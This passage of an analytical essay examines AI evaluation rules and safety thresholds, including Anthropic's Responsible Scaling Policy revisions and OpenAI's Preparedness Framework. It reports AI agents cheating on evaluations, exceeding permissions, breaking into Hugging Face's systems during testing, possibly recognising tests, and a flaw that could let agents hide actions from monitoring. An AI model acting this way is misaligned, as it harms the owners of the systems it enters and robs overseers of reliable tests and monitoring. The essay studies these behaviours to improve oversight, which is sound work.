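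One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI takes real conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new model write the replies. On coding tasks from its own employees, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400, a higher rate than for GPT-5.5. This method gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. If a model behaves the same way in artificial and realistic tests, it matters less whether it can tell them apart.

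METR found the cheating it saw somewhat reassuring, because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI detected and reported it. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since they might have learned to hide it. Evidence could still count against this view, because METR says that deep access to a developer's internal systems would help. The view therefore differs from calling the mirror test faulty whenever a species fails, which no result could count against. METR claims only that a good result in a test before release can't settle the matter without that further evidence, and this seems right for any model that may recognise the test.

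### Agents that left the test environment

Some procedures also assumed that a system's actions during a test would have no effects outside it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks* describes the break-in as one of a series of incidents in which agents broke rules to pursue their goals in an evaluation.

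Companies paused some of their work, and evaluators began to measure this behaviour. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about and tested its own models. A result of 0% also does not rule out rare violations. If OpenAI had run 100 trials, a model that exceeded its permissions 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of showing no violations.

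Outside organisations have built similar tests. In October, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench put the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in December the security company Gray Swan found rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both tests found a much lower rate for Claude than for Gemini or Grok, which is good evidence that they detect a real difference. But each rate also depends on what the organisation counts as cheating and how tempting it makes the shortcuts, so it can't be treated as a property of the model alone.

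### Whether better drafting would have been enough

A defender of fixed procedures can reply that these evaluators wrote incomplete rules. For ARC-AGI-3 this is largely true. Researchers already knew that harnesses could change scores dramatically, so ARC Prize could have decided at launch how to treat companies' general settings. It could have found the problem with the cap by arithmetic alone. The unlucky level was harder to foresee, but a careful review of the human trials might have revealed it.

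Better drafting would also have prevented some of the cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" are sometimes effective. Evaluators could have planned from the start to record whether agents stayed within their limits. But writing down a limit doesn't enforce it. In OpenAI's new test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in almost half of cases.

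METR's rule on cheating covered GPT-5.6 Sol's case and gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but that estimate was unreliable because it depended too heavily on the rule. More careful wording would not have fixed this. METR could decide in advance that if different treatments of cheating lead to very different estimates, it will publish them all and endorse none. It did this in June without having committed to it, but with a written commitment nobody could suspect it of abandoning a number because it disliked the result.

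Careful drafting of the procedure also cannot deal with a model that has learned the test or recognises it. A rule can forbid developers from training on the tasks, but testers still need evidence about whether anyone did. No wording can guarantee that a model will behave the same way when it does not detect a test.

The reply also makes a mistake in logic. We can now think of a clause that would have covered each surprise, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have written one set of clauses to cover every surprise, including those still to come. Extra clauses can also cause new problems, as when a good program for naming the months failed under the firm's ban on lists of answers. Even a clear clause can become outdated. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of each run on its private games at $10,000, but all 12 of the Astra runs it reported cost between $17,332 and $49,791. If ARC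 Prize had followed the policy strictly, it would have had no official result for the strongest model it had tested.

Evaluators can leave some verdicts to human judgement, as courts do when they ask whether someone took reasonable care. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A researcher can recognise that a clever design is worthless even if no written rule anticipated it, but software can't do this reliably. However, a developer can't know beforehand exactly what the researcher will accept, and she might score a design more generously if she knew whose model had produced it. Before anyone submits a design,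 METR could decide to hide the models' names from her.

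## Oversight thresholds and the rules for changing them

Hiding the models' names stops a researcher from favouring one of them, but it can't stop a company from changing how it responds to a score. If a company decides in advance to release its model at 80 points and the model scores 78, the managers can lower the threshold without changing the test. Developers of the most powerful models face the same temptation with more at stake, because their thresholds determine when they must add safeguards or stop training.

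### Why companies bind themselves in advance

The promise not to release below 80 cost the firm nothing in March, when no model had failed, but keeping it in April costs the firm whatever it would have earned from the model. The managers may have made the promise sincerely and still feel that a score of 78 is close enough. They set the threshold early because they expected their later judgement to be worse.

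A threshold also affects what people do before the test. Suppose the next model will need safeguards that cost $10 million if engineers start building them now. If they wait and the threshold blocks the release, the delay and the late work will cost $30 million. If managers think the firm will enforce the threshold with probability p, the expected cost of waiting is $30p million. They should therefore start now only if p is more than a third. If they think enforcement is less likely than that, they will wait, and the threshold will produce no safeguards before the test.

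Anthropic designed its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to require specified safeguards if a model reached a specified level of capability. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Although the company is judging its own policy, the claim is plausible because it wrote the requirement before any model needed the safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

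Holding firm to a threshold is a mistake if the threshold is in the wrong place. Anthropic at first treated a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it later decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't call for them. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. A company should keep a commitment that becomes burdensome and change one that is shown to be mistaken, but usually the company itself decides which of these has happened.

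### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with a plan for Anthropic and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic intends to follow the plan whatever its competitors do, but it won't promise to follow the recommendations alone.

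Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases beyond these two.

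The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

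Anthropic had also found its thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended.

Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A critic can object that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors aren't pausing, because that is when it is hard to keep. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it says it already expected that a single company couldn't achieve some of the later safeguards alone. GovAI concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That is a good reason to prefer the new policy to a promise Anthropic would break, but it doesn't show that the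 new policy is better than keeping the promise.

Anthropic learned that the tests were ambiguous, but that finding supports clearer thresholds or more caution, and Anthropic had added the safeguards when it was unsure. It also learned that governments had not acted, which showed the disadvantage of acting alone but not how dangerous the models were. The burden of compliance, including the risk of falling behind, therefore seems to have prompted most of the change, as Anthropic largely admits.

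The change could still be right. If pausing alone would make the world less safe, the old rule was bad regardless of how it affected Anthropic. To show this, the company would need evidence about its competitors, such as how close they are and how their safeguards compare. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish such a comparison if it concludes that the risk from the industry is high and uses this argument to justify going ahead. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

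Later in 2026, Anthropic did delay training new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays the company's statement that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. A company can therefore pause without having pledged to, but nobody could have relied on this delay in advance.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

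OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. When it published the framework, OpenAI had not written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

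On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August and classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

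The threshold did constrain how OpenAI classified its own best model. In September the company applied the definition it had written in April 2025, even though the label "High" would have been more convenient. The action required at the threshold was much less strict. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the Critical level as "do not train further", but the written rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards. OpenAI could do that in August while some of its training continued.

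Another post about the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had complained that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's release illustrates the problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework tells staff to set a target for each safeguard, but outsiders can't tell whether they set this one before they saw the result. An internal group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides, although the board can reverse the decision.

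OpenAI expected to make the update first, but it apparently came too late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Four weeks after classifying Astra as Critical, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI also changed its practices after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Until then it had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It then extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its strongest models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. In September another agent got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier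 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of development and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

New knowledge clearly prompted these changes, because the incidents exposed gaps in OpenAI's defences, and closing them took time and money. It is less clear whether the changes were sufficient. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

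### Telling new knowledge from the cost of compliance

Neither company promised to keep its policy unchanged. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called itself a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own policy. Revising a policy is therefore not a breach in itself, so an outsider has to look at what prompted each revision.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. This may well be correct, but Anthropic cited no new finding, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. When a company first uses a long-available argument just as a rule is about to apply, that is some evidence that the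 cost of complying prompted the change. A memo making the same argument a year earlier would be evidence against this, as would a plan showing that Anthropic could have met the old standard.

It also helps to ask whether a change goes further than the finding behind it. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that it finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. The rushed tests support a longer interval, but not necessarily one twice as long. Anthropic also dropped a requirement to test models early enough to leave a sixfold margin before a dangerous level, because nobody could predict such margins with confidence. That change looks more like learning, since the company had found that it couldn't reliably follow the rule.

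A stricter rule is less suspicious than a looser one, but only if it burdens the company. Version 3.4, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. Anthropic's previous report already met this standard, so the new rule is little evidence of the company's motives. The same version loosened the rule on who must receive the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

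The evidence doesn't always show why a company changed a threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. In its example, if the effective resources behind a model normally grow by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate means they grow by a factor of 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI must speed up progress overall and not just prevent a slowdown. Suppose the yearly factor would have fallen to 3 without AI, and AI keeps it at 9. AI has then doubled the rate it would otherwise have been, but the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is a sensible aim. But the clarification also makes the threshold harder to reach, and only the company's internal discussions could show whether it expected to reach the threshold soon.

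### Trials that can change partway through

Because motives are so hard to establish, it is safer to limit what a change can achieve. Medical researchers do this by setting rules in advance for how a trial may change.

Suppose a company tests a drug that doesn't work. If it analyses the results once, at the 5% significance level, it has a 5% chance of a false success. If it also looks halfway through and stops if that result is significant, the chance rises to about 8.3%, and with five evenly spaced looks it is about 14%. Statisticians keep the overall chance at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For a trial with two looks, the rule Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 sets the significance level at 2.94% for both. The rule Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 sets it at about 0.5% halfway through and about 4.8% at the end.

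Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a more flexible method in 1994. Researchers calculate a p-value for each half of the trial, using different patients. This is the probability of a result at least as good if the drug doesn't work. The trial succeeds if the two p-values multiplied together are no more than 0.0087. For a useless drug, the chance that this product is no more than c is:

c(1 − ln c)

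With c = 0.0087, this is 0.0087 × 5.74, or 5%. Researchers can redesign the second half after seeing the first, even in ways they hadn't foreseen, because a useless drug still won't work on new patients, whatever the reasons for the change.

The firm could use this method to test whether its model solves more than 70% of customers' tasks. A model that solves exactly 70% would score 78 or more about 4.8% of the time, so the first p-value is 0.048. The second can then be at most 0.0087/0.048, or about 0.18, which requires a score of 75 or more on 100 new tasks. After seeing the April score, the firm could still decide to use 200 new tasks, though the required score would change. But it must have chosen the method beforehand, and it can't discard the April score.

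This partly answers Rubin's objection that nobody can calculate an error rate for a plan that allows unforeseen changes. An evaluator can calculate one if each change applies only to new data. But the calculation covers only errors due to chance, so it wouldn't help the firm whose hidden tests reject correct programs.

Trials also limit who sees the early results. The FDA's guidance on adaptive designs recommends keeping comparisons between treated and untreated patients from the people running the trial. An independent committee usually examines these comparisons and advises whether to continue, so the sponsor can't change the trial in response to poor early results.

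### Medical software with permission to change

The FDA has a related system for medical devices. The maker of an authorised device normally needs another review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which the maker may want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new review.

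Suppose a program marks possible tumours on lung scans, and its maker plans to retrain it for two more brands of scanner. Under the protocol, the new version must find at least 90% of tumours in a set of scans reserved for testing and do no worse than the old version on the scanners it already supports. If it finds only 88%, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker also wants the program to detect pneumonia, it needs a new review, because the FDA didn't consider that use.

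These plans let a product change while its test stays the same, but the firm wants to change the test. It can still copy the plans' division of authority. The FDA reviews the permitted changes before anyone knows the results, and the maker generally can't change the plan later without the FDA's approval.

### What a workable revision rule would contain

The firm should list in advance the events that allow it to reconsider a threshold, such as an independent report of a faulty task, a security incident or a fixed date. A disappointing score shouldn't be on the list. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, and in 2025 Anthropic undertook to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. These commitments require reviews but don't prevent changes at other times. Anthropic comes closer to such a limit with its safety goals, saying it will "strive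 to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it couldn't meet it.

The person who decides on a change shouldn't gain from it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his delegate decides. Anthropic already applies stricter criteria to the outsiders who review its risk reports. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't depend entirely on work from it and similar companies. Anthropic could require approval from people who meet the same criteria before it loosens a threshold.

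After a change, the company should apply both the old and new rules for a while, for example by reporting whether each new model passes the current threshold and whether it would have passed the March one. Anthropic does something similar when its risk reports discuss whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry, which lets readers see how far its practice falls short of them.

The company should also apply a looser rule only to later results. In 2024 Anthropic still recorded its evaluations as three days late, even though the new six-month interval would have allowed the delay. Under the same approach, April's score of 78 stands and the company must test the model again on new tasks, which is harsh if the model should have scored 82. Tighter rules should usually apply at once. This caution is easy to justify for a model that could attack hospitals, but less so for one that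 sorts invoices, where withholding a good model may do more harm than releasing a bad one.

In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capability that companies would share and could adjust as safety methods improved. Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because caution put it at a competitive disadvantage, which shared limits would reduce. But InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published.

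### The legal case for continuing evaluation

Triggers are useless if nobody checks for them after a system is in use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that US public law already provides a basis for requiring continued evaluation. They describe a law school that nearly bought an AI system under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it, but had the restriction removed at the last minute.

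A federal agency would have had firmer grounds to refuse. White House budget office rules require agencies to test high-impact AI systems in realistic conditions before use, get an independent review of their risk assessments, and monitor the systems afterwards. Ho and colleagues connect these rules to older laws that require agencies to measure whether their programmes and purchases work. They also argue, on practical grounds, that a fixed benchmark can't capture how people use a system or how its performance changes over time.

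The rules govern what agencies use and buy, so they don't determine when OpenAI must stop training a model. Ho and colleagues also warn that evaluators often lack independence and money. Continued evaluation also raises the risk of false alarms. If an agency tests for a decline every month at the 5% level, using new data each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a correction like the ones researchers use in drug trials.

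### Whether revision rules need revision rules

Suppose the firm appoints an outside committee to approve changes to its threshold, then finds that the committee takes four months to answer. The firm now has a good reason to change its revision rule. If the managers can change the rule alone, they can also replace the committee whenever it refuses them. If they need permission from a second committee, someone must have the power to change that one too.

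This resembles the regress of justifications that divided Laudan and Worrall, but the problem here is who can change the rules rather than how to justify them. The firm needs to stop people who dislike a result from changing the rules in time to escape it, which doesn't require a rule that nobody could ever question. It could apply any change in the revision rule only to models that it starts training afterwards. The managers could then replace the whole committee without helping the April model, so a third rule would add little.

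The FDA's system shows how a short series of rules can work. The maker of the tumour software can't change its plan alone, and the FDA can't change the law that allows such plans, but Congress can. Each body acts more slowly than the one before and has less interest in the product. Hart argued that a legal system ends in a similar way, with a basic rule that exists because officials accept it and use it to decide what counts as law, not because a further rule makes it valid. The series therefore ends in a practice, which people can still change.

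The people who can change a voluntary company policy are too close to the people it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of its policy, and the company only has to publish it on or before the day it takes effect. Requiring several months' notice before loosening any rule would be an easy improvement, since employees and outsiders could object before anyone benefited from the change. But the board could also abolish the notice period, unless a contract or law prevented it. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.
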